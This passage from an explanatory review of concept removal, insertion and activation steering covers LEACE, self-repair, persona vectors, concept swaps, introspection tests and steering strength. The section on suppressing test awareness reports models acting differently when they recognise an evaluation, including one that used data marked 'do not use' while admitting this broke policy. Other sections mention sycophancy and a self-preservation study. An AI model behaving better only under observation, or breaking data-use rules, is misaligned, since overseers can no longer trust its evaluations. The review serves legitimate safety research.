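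To stop later layers from recovering a concept, the LEACE researchers applied the method to the input of every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They worked upwards from the first layer because each edit changes the activations above it. They then measured how well models predicted text without linear information about parts of speech, in bits per byte (lower is better):

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
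|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Guessing from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information, and the comparison with random directions supports this. But after the edits, both Pythia models did worse than a baseline that ignores context, which losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't cause. Some of the damage probably came from activations unlike those the models normally produce, or from the loss of other information that the edits also removed.

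### Freezing the neurons for a word

When Wu and colleagues held the neurons in a word's pattern at zero, LLaMA-3-8B could avoid the word even when the prompt made it likely. This shows that the neurons can affect whether the word appears. Wu and colleagues don't report a success rate, the number of prompts they tried, or the effect of zeroing the same number of other neurons.

The last omission matters because their rule can select neurons that are steady but not distinctive, like neuron 1 in the earlier three-neuron example. Zeroing that pattern sets neuron 3 to its usual value for other words, but it also moves neuron 1 away from 1.0, its average for both "cheese" and other words. If many neurons in a real pattern are like neuron 1, freezing could disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with cheese. Setting each neuron to its average for other words would avoid this.

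It's also unclear why freezing these neurons should stop the model from producing "cheese", since the pattern for having just read the word differs from the pattern for being about to produce it. If Wu and colleagues froze neurons in the first pattern, as the text suggests, the two patterns may share important neurons, or the intervention may have disrupted more than the model's ability to produce that word.

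A model that avoids a word may still have the concept. It might no longer write "cheese" but still write "cheddar" or describe a yellow dairy product. To test whether the concept is gone, an experimenter would have to count these substitutes too, and would also have to check that the model still writes normally about other things.

### Duplicate encodings and self-repair

A concept can survive after a pattern is removed because the model stores it in more than one place. Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM had more than one number unit, and a transformer may hold copies of a concept at other tokens. Wu and colleagues found more recurring patterns in their small recurrent networks than there were words in the training sequences, so a network may have several patterns for one word. They caution that their clustering method might have created the extra patterns.

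Later layers can also compensate for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward block with the same block's output on other prompts. They then compared the block's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer with how far that logit fell after the replacement.

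The logit usually fell by less than the direct contribution, even though the removal also deprived later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention at layer 18 in one example, attention at layer 20 contributed more than before. At the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

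Part of the compensation came from late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the logit of the preferred answer. Suppose attention raises the logit of "baseball" by 2, and a later feed-forward block lowers it by 1.4 in response. Removing the attention output also removes that reduction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The logit avoids 70% of the expected drop even though no other component has started raising it in place of attention.

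Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied between prompts.

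Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Suppose the final hidden state is (8, 6), where the first entry supports the right word. The state's length is 10, so if normalisation divides by the length and then multiplies by 10, the right word's logit is 8. Removing a head that contributed 2 to the first entry changes the state to (6, 6), which has a length of about 8.5. The logit is then 10 × 6 / 8.5, or about 7.1, so it falls by only 0.9 although the head contributed 2.

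Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. Zeroing one head they examined sometimes raised the right word's logit, even though the head had been supporting that word. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

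Because of self-repair, removing a component is an unreliable way to measure its importance. A small effect could mean that the component does little or that others compensate for its loss. But both teams removed whole components, not a concept's direction, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether features show the same effect. We therefore can't use the 70% figure to estimate how much of a concept like "cheese" would return.

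One response is to build a model with a layer that makes removal easier. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model in which every logit is a linear function of the activations of named concepts. An experimenter can delete one concept's contribution at that layer, and no later layer can restore it. But other concepts may overlap with it, so a model without "tenant-landlord legal relations" might still discuss a security deposit through concepts such as contracts or housing. Guide Labs demonstrates removal with a single example, and its test of 2,000 texts covers only insertion.

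### Persona vectors: subtracting later or adding during training

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a written description of a trait and takes a difference of means between two groups of responses. The researchers proposed two ways to suppress a trait. One subtracts its vector while the model generates text. The other, preventative steering, adds the vector during training and leaves it out afterwards.

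Adding an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of it the model learns, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model has a value of 2 along the sycophancy direction, and the training texts push it towards 10. Ordinary training changes the weights until they raise the value by 8. If the experimenter adds a vector that supplies 6 during training, the weights only need to supply the other 2. When the vector is removed after training, the model has a value of 4 instead of 10.

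Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested both methods for sycophancy and hallucination in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Before training on texts that showed a trait, the models scored 4% to 34% for that trait; afterward, they scored 89% to 100%. Preventative steering at the highest strength, 3, reduced the trained models' scores to 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination. Subtraction during generation brought both traits below 6%, but the comparison isn't fair because Tang and colleagues applied subtraction to the original models, which showed much less of the traits.

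Subtraction sometimes made the text much less coherent. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting the hallucination pattern at strength 3 lowered the coherence score to 40%, though it stayed above 89% in the other cases. Preventative steering left coherence about the same. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed.

Chen and Arditi, two of the method's developers, recommend preventative steering because it preserves MMLU accuracy. Tang and colleagues didn't measure MMLU for subtraction, so their results don't show whether subtraction reduces capability more. They found that preventative steering changes how models respond to harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 72.3% to 4.4%, a far larger change than in hallucination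 itself. In Llama, steering against sycophancy raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same benchmark. These are single runs, so the small increase may be noise, but the large drop suggests that the hallucination vector also affects refusal.

### Suppressing test awareness

Models sometimes recognise that a scenario is a safety test, and this may make them behave better. To check whether it does, developers can suppress the activations that go with this recognition and run the test again.

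Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports suppressing sparse autoencoder features, including one for "fake or suspicious content". *Tim Hua's Shortform* says the researchers also used vectors from contrasting sentences that described a scenario as real or fictional. Suppression made the model mention testing less often and, in some experiments, behave worse. In one scenario, the model normally refused to train on user data marked "do not use", but with the feature suppressed it used the data while stating that this violated the policy. The rate of concerning behaviour never exceeded that of either of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

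Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, so the change in behaviour doesn't show that the model was deliberately deceiving its testers. A feature for suspicious content may also contribute to caution in general, in which case suppressing it could worsen behaviour in real situations too.

Anthropic also tested whether the features predict misbehaviour without any intervention, using 1,000 responses to 100 prompts that tempted the model to misbehave. Among responses that didn't mention testing, they did so better than chance, but only weakly. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports that Anthropic also studied suppression in that later model.

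An experiment is clearer when the model is known to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often during tests. A steering vector then made it behave in tests as it did in ordinary use. They had built the vector from the model as it was before this training, so the vector could not simply encode the trained habit.

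Other results are less encouraging. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), steering vectors had less effect on test-dependent behaviour than a line in the prompt saying the scenario was not an evaluation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness did not increase measured self-preservation in either of the two steered models.

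That second result could mean that test awareness had not been hiding any self-preservation, or that some of the awareness remained. Counting how often a model mentions testing can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. A probe might detect unspoken awareness, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that probes can respond to the format of a prompt instead. A better check would include a behaviour like Hua and colleagues' type hints in the same experiment. If the type hints became as rare as in ordinary use and self-preservation still didn't rise, incomplete removal would be a less likely explanation.

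## Does an inserted concept reach the model's reasoning, or only its wording?

A pattern for "cheese" could make a model write about cheese just by raising the logits of words such as "cheddar" and "crackers". To test whether an inserted concept does more, researchers replace one concept with another inside the model and ask a question whose answer depends on it. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Texas, and an experimenter replaces its pattern for Texas with the one for California. If the model still answers "Austin", the edit has failed. If it answers "California", the edit has only made that word more likely. If it answers "Sacramento", that would suggest that later layers used the inserted concept to work out the answer.

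Even "Sacramento" isn't conclusive evidence that the concept reached the model's reasoning, because the word is associated with California. Suppose the logits were 10 for "Austin", 6 for "Sacramento" and 2 for "California", and the edit added 5 to every word connected with California. "Sacramento" would then have the highest logit, 11, even though the model had not looked up any capital, because the question had already raised the logits of capitals. This explanation is less plausible when the answer has no fixed association with the inserted concept, as in arithmetic.

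### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this experiment on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". They first trained a second network, related to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features. They used this network to trace which features contributed to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

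The tracing describes an imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

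The suppression results show that the state and the request for a capital contribute separately to the answer. They don't rule out the word-association explanation, and a network could even look up capitals by adding up such associations. Some replacements needed a stronger injection, typically when the new place was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these concepts fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had activated.

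A swap involving addition is harder to explain by association. The model has features that respond when it adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and they promote answers ending in 5. The same features were active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing these features with the ones for 9 + 9 changed only the last digit of the prediction, giving 1998, as the new sum requires.

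### Replacing a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed both features there and injected one for "green", the probabilities for the last word of the line changed. The same edit at any other token had no effect.

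The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model replace "like" with a word that leads more naturally to "habit". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". A higher chance of writing "rabbit" would not by itself explain why the rest of the line leads up to the word so well.

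In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "green" or "rabbit", in 70% of cases. However, the injected words often broke the rhyme, as when a line ending in "green" followed one ending in "fall". Some lines also made little sense, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the successes printed for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the 70% may include a few lines that end in a related word rather than the injected one.

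These are favourable cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the examples show that such mechanisms exist but don't indicate how common the mechanisms are.

### Fillers and roles

Arithmetic, unlike the question about capitals, depends on order, which a simple sum of concept vectors can't capture. McCoy and colleagues therefore use tensor product representations, which their co-author Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s. These represent a structure through its elements, called fillers, and their positions, called roles. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object.

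Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table containing every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Suppose the vectors are

cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1)

Leaving out the verb, we get

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
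| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two sentences now have different representations, and we can recover who did what. To find the subject of the first sentence, we take the dot product of each row with (1, 1) and divide by 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". Using (1, −1) instead gives (3, 1), the vector for "dogs".

To test whether networks store information this way, McCoy and colleagues fit the formula

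h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to the hidden states of a trained network. Their method, called DISCOVER, learns the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant vector b. The researchers choose the set of roles beforehand. They then feed the formula's output to the rest of the network in place of its own hidden state and check whether it still gives the right answer.

Because the formula is a sum, they can replace one part of it. Write T(role: filler) for W(f ⊗ r), the contribution of one pair. To change the last letter of the list Q, M, Z to U, they compute

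h becomes h − T(third: Z) + T(third: U)

In the toy example, replacing "dogs" with "cows", represented as (0, 2), changes all four numbers in the rows for "cats chase dogs", from (4, −2) and (3, 1) to (1, 1) and (4, 0). This edit comes from an equation for how the network stores structure, whereas ordinary steering vectors usually come from averages over examples.

### Editing lists, sums and sentences

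McCoy and colleagues first studied small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They trained ten copies of one, a gated recurrent unit network, to reverse lists. This network reads the list into a single vector and writes the output from that vector. When they replaced the vector with the formula's version, every copy gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time. The best roles combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. A version of the formula that gave every letter the same role did poorly, so the networks store the letters' order.

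They then edited parts of the stored lists. For example, changing C to D in W, X, C should make the network write D, X, W instead of C, X, W. The edits worked almost perfectly in the recurrent networks, in simple feed-forward networks, and in transformers modified to pass the whole list through one vector. A general preference for D would not be enough to produce this result, because the network has to put the new letter in the right place and leave the others unchanged. But in these networks all the information goes through one vector, so the original letter can't remain elsewhere.

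GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was a harder test because it has a hidden state for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues gave it arithmetic, logic and Python problems and three grammar tasks. When they replaced its hidden states for the varying part of each prompt with their formula's output, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

One of their edits uses the problem −2 + 3 × −4, whose answer is −14. They change the filler 3 to 8 and keep its role, which specifies its position, its sign and the operators so far. The model should then answer −2 + 8 × −4 = −34. This kind of edit succeeded 97.8% of the time. Making certain answers more likely wouldn't explain this, because the right answer depends on the rest of the problem. In 5 + 3 × 2, for example, the same change should turn 11 into 21.

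McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. The average accuracy was 90.3%, and the results included:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Change a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Change how often a function repeats a list | 100% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
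| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Most of these results are above the overall average, so the remaining kinds must have done worse on average. GPT-OSS gets only 76% of the logic problems right without any edit, which may explain part of the difference.

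Moving a relative clause is a particularly good test because it can require a change elsewhere. When the model rewrote sentences in the present tense, moving the clause to a plural subject also required making the clause's verb plural. McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed only a word's place in the sequence. Edits based on sentence structure worked well, while those based only on word order had low accuracy.

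These edits are much more extensive than adding one vector at one layer. The researchers hypothesize that every token in the prompt also stores the tokens before it, so changing 3 to 8 means editing the number's own token and every later token in the prompt, at all layers. Editing only the target token worked almost as well for changing fillers, but much less well for changing roles. The model apparently stores a number's identity mostly at that number's token and spreads information about structure more widely.

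The arithmetic edit is therefore much like putting an 8 in the prompt. It shows that the calculation uses the edited number, but not where in the network the calculation happens. But in the capital experiment, Texas never appeared in the prompt, so the edit replaced something the model had inferred.

The tasks are also narrow. Every arithmetic problem has one multiplication and one addition, with whole numbers from −9 to 9. The researchers designed a separate set of roles for each task. They studied only one large model this way because it took over 3,000 hours of GPU time.

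Another test measured whether DISCOVER could construct pairs of fillers and roles that were left out of its training. It clearly beat the chance baseline on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The arithmetic edits work, but there is less evidence that the model combines numbers with positions systematically rather than storing each combination separately.

In seven large models, they also edited the hidden state at the full stop after a sentence or list. The edits worked well, but a separately trained network read out the results. This shows that the hidden state contains the information in an editable form, but it doesn't show that the original models use it.

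### Swapping an unspoken conclusion

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied concepts that a model infers but doesn't write down. They developed the Jacobian lens, which finds a vector for each token in the vocabulary. First they measure how a small change to the hidden state at one layer affects the final hidden state, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. If u contains the output weights for a word, the word's vector is

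v = Jᵀu

A small change Δh then raises the word's logit by about v·Δh on average, at the current position or a later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to output the word.

To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers calculate how much of each word's vector the hidden state contains and exchange the two amounts. For example, if the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), a hidden state of (2.6, 0.8, 5) contains 2 of "spider", 1 of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap, it contains 1 of "spider", 2 of "ant" and the same remainder, which gives (2.2, 1.6, 5).

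Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer changed from 8 to 6, not to "ant", even though the lens selects vectors for their effect on wording. In a couplet, they replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light", and the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme.

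They repeated the test on 50 factual prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, replacing that step with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that follows from the replacement became the model's top-ranked answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might work because it already contains some of the vector for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers. If the intermediate swaps worked by adding part of the answer's vector, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth in the network. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This difference is better evidence of a reasoning step than the changed answers alone.

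Next, they tested the same swap on different questions. Replacing France with China should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101 (53%). Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and failed most often where the original concept had been weakly present. The model may handle small numbers through other directions. McCoy and colleagues successfully edited numbers in GPT-OSS using a different kind of vector.

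Sometimes a swap changed the answers to questions without changing the style of the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then swapped the vectors for two languages at the tokens of the question that followed. For one Spanish passage, the results were:

| Task | No swap | "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
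| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, which contains a French sentence, switches language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across all eight passages. The passages were unedited, so the model could still have read the correct language from them. It did so when continuing the text but not when answering most of the questions. Inserting a concept can therefore affect what the model infers while almost never changing the words it chooses for ordinary text.

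An experiment on line length gives weaker evidence for a similar point. The model read text with line breaks at a regular width, and the researchers swapped the vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties. When asked for the width of one passage, the model changed its answer from 46 to 65, and when asked for the first letter of the count, it changed from F to S. But when it continued the text, its line breaks stayed where they were. The lens hadn't detected any numbers during that task, so the swap had little to exchange. The unchanged line breaks show that the model can use the width without these vectors, but not what it uses instead.

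Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of a concept's pattern these effects require. For 90 two-step prompts, they made a vector for the unspoken concept by averaging hidden states, without using the lens. They then split it into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest:

| What they swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The part made of lens vectors | 61% |
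| The remaining part | 28% |
| The remaining part, with the lens vectors held at their original values | 6% |

Much of an inserted vector may therefore have little influence on the model's conclusion. The smaller part that does influence it could do so partly through a subspace illusion, in which an edit activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the effect of removing these vectors. At each token, they projected out the ten most active lens vectors over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification. On the GSM8K maths problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They suggest that written steps replace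 some of the information the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

All the main experiments use Anthropic's models, whose activations outsiders can't edit. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. This is a first outside check of the method, but it doesn't test the success rates.

### Can a model name an inserted concept?

Another way to test whether an inserted concept reaches more than the wording is to ask the model whether it notices anything. A model's explanations of itself in ordinary conversation can't settle this, because it may be repeating the kinds of explanation found in its training data. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but their tracing showed that it had estimated the total and worked out the last digit in parallel. Inserting a known concept partly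 solves this problem, because the experimenter knows what a correct report would be.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this design on several Claude models. The experimenter adds a concept's vector to the residual stream, tells the model that someone may have implanted a thought, and asks whether it notices one and what it is about. The concepts included ordinary nouns and properties of text, such as being in capital letters. Anthropic had announced the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

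Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. The strongest model detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials, according to a summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model guessing from all possible concepts would very rarely be right, so 20% is well above chance, but the model still failed in most trials. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

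A hit rate has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a model that always claimed to notice an injected thought would have a perfect hit rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate hit rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained assistant role, so they attribute the ability mainly to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Zero false alarms is stronger evidence when there are more trials. If a model gave none in 100 trials, for example, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

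The main objection is that the vector may simply bias the answer. A vector for "volcano" makes the word "volcano" more likely, so the model might name it without detecting anything. Adding a vector might also push the model from "no" to "yes", whatever the question. Trials without an injection can't rule out either effect, because they contain no vector to cause it. To test for the second effect, researchers can add the same vectors while asking questions whose answer is clearly no, such as whether people can breathe underwater.

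Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, provide evidence that the first kind of bias isn't the full explanation. They replicated the detection experiment extensively in large open models and found that the models could often detect that something was unusual without reliably identifying the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". If a model reported an anomaly only because the injection made "volcano" more likely, we wouldn't expect it to then guess "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly.

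However, this finding weakens the claim that the inserted concept's content reaches the report. A model could detect an unusual hidden state and then guess. The finding also fits a general bias towards "yes", which a disturbance could produce whatever the vector represents.

In Macar and colleagues' more detailed account of detection, some later features promote "no" as the default answer, and an injection activates earlier features that suppress those later ones. Removing the model's refusal direction substantially increased detection, as did adding a bias vector trained for the purpose. The model may therefore detect more injections than it normally reports. But a higher hit rate is evidence of better detection only if false alarms don't also increase, and a mechanism that suppresses "no" must also distinguish an injection from other unusual activations.

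Researchers can also train models to make these reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that answered "I detect an injected thought about volcano" although that concept had not appeared in its training. The model must therefore have learned something more general than a list of vectors and their names. It could still have learned only to say whichever word an unusual vector promotes. Such a report would accurately describe part of its hidden state, but it wouldn't show that the model can describe states it produces by itself.

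Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model could name an injected concept separately from whether it could detect the injection. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought and left the model to fill in the concept. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" at every token of the user's message, the model named the injected concept in most trials. As a control, they checked the other positions in the reply, where the vector did not make the model output "lightning".

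This control does not rule out a constant bias toward the injected word, because such a bias could change the output only where the experimenter expects a report. Suppose the vector raises the logit of "lightning" by 6 throughout the reply. Where the grammar requires a verb, "lightning" might start 15 below the top word and end 9 below it, so the output would not change. Where the reply names a thought, "lightning" might start only 4 below "elephant" and end 2 above it. Asking the model to name any noun, with the same vector present, would show how often it says "lightning" when it isn't asked about its thoughts.

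Gurnee and colleagues also used ordinary concept vectors. They made each one by taking the hidden state before the reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The part of these vectors made of lens vectors, about 6% to 7% of the variance, produced correct reports nearly as often as the lens vectors themselves. The rest produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. The reports therefore depend mainly on the lens part, but the lens selects directions that make the model say a word, so a bias towards that word would produce the same result.

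A better test would ask about a consequence of the concept. With "spider" injected, the experimenter could ask the model how many legs the subject of its thought has. Making the word "spider" more likely would not be enough to produce "eight".

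## How strong should the change be, where should it be made, and what else does it alter?

As an added vector gets stronger, the model's text usually changes little at first, then expresses the intended concept, and eventually becomes repetitive or nonsensical. These thresholds differ between models, layers and vectors because the effect depends on how long the added vector is compared with the hidden state.

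### Angle and length

Suppose a hidden state has length 100, and the steering vector v has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. Adding v at strength a gives a new hidden state of length √(100² + a²) and turns it towards v by the angle whose tangent is a/100:

| Strength | Turn towards v | New length | Similarity of two unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6° | 100.5 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 17° | 104 | 0.08 |
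| 100 | 45° | 141 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 79° | 510 | 0.96 |

The last column is the cosine similarity between two hidden states of this kind, which were perpendicular before we added the same vector to both. At strength 500 they are almost identical, so later layers have little information to distinguish the two tokens. This may be one reason strongly steered models repeat themselves.

The same steering strength can affect tokens differently because it turns longer hidden states less. At strength 100, for example, a hidden state of length 200 turns by only 27°. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured hidden-state lengths in seven open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, about three-quarters of the way up each network. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation of the length was 6% to 9% of the average in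 Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. Hidden states also get longer in higher layers, so a strength that works at one layer may have little effect at a higher one.

### How the effect and the damage grow

To compare changes of the same size, Aparin and Gaintseva fix the angle and work out the strength separately for each token. If r is the hidden state's length, c its present cosine similarity with v, and γ the similarity they want, the strength is

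a = r·(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

With r = 100 and γ = 0.5, a hidden state that starts at c = 0.1 needs a strength of 47, while one that starts at −0.1 needs 67.

They used differences of means to steer the models towards truthful answers, positive sentiment and non-toxic text. They measured the damage by the models' perplexity on Wikipedia passages. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text worse, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The table shows the results for a method that turns the hidden state without changing its length. The second column gives the strength that ordinary addition would need to produce the same turn if r = 100 and c = 0.

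| Target similarity | Equivalent strength | Average gain on the task | Perplexity compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.6 points | 1.1 times |
| 0.3 | 31 | 6.0 points | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 58 | 6.7 points | 8.0 times |
| 0.7 | 98 | 3.5 points | 152 times |

Increasing the strength from 0.3 to 0.5 adds less than a point to the task score but nearly quintuples perplexity. At 0.7, the gain in task score falls by half.

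Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a wider safe range with a gentler method. Models often reject a valid argument because its conclusion is false, as in "Dolphins have fins; all things that have fins live in the desert; therefore dolphins live in the desert." The researchers trained a small network to predict the hidden state p that the model would have for the same argument with letters in place of the nouns, and blended it in:

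h becomes (1 − a)·h + a·p

Perplexity rose by at most 5% at the best strengths, about 0.4 to 0.6, and by more than 10% only at 0.8 and above. The average score in English, which combines accuracy with a penalty for being swayed by plausibility, rose from 58 to 97 across six models. But a strength of 0.5 here means moving halfway to a predicted hidden state, so it can't be compared with a multiplier of 0.5 on a steering vector. The predicted state also approximates one that the model produces on real input, which probably helps keep the activations within their normal range.

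The same intervention lowered accuracy on a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test. Accuracy fell more in factual subjects such as geography than in formal logic and abstract algebra, as expected from a method that suppresses an argument's subject matter.

### Which layer

An edit at an early layer passes through many later layers, which can transform the vector into something the experimenter didn't intend. After an edit at a late layer, few attention layers remain to carry the concept to other tokens, so the vector mostly makes particular words more likely. For example, the last-layer vector that improved maths scores did so by making "To" a more likely first word. Middle layers are a compromise, but they aren't always best. Contrastive activation addition worked best near the middle of Llama 2, while the wedding vector worked best much nearer the start of GPT-2-XL.

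Maraia and colleagues compared the model's activations for valid and invalid arguments written with letters, then steered the layers where the two sets of activations were least similar. They steered layers 21 to 25 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, but 18 to 22 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is closer to three-quarters of the way up. This method finds the layers where validity is easiest to detect, but steering may not work well there. A more direct test would be to steer at each layer in turn and measure the results. Each test should rotate the hidden state by the same angle, because a fixed steering strength has less effect in higher layers, where the hidden states are longer vectors.

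### Which tokens, heads and neurons

The simplest method changes every token equally. Maraia and colleagues instead leave the instructions unchanged and increase the strength steadily from the first token of the argument to the last. With a maximum of 0.5, a token halfway through the argument gets a strength of 0.25. They run the model twice because the hidden state at the last token determines the target for all the earlier ones.

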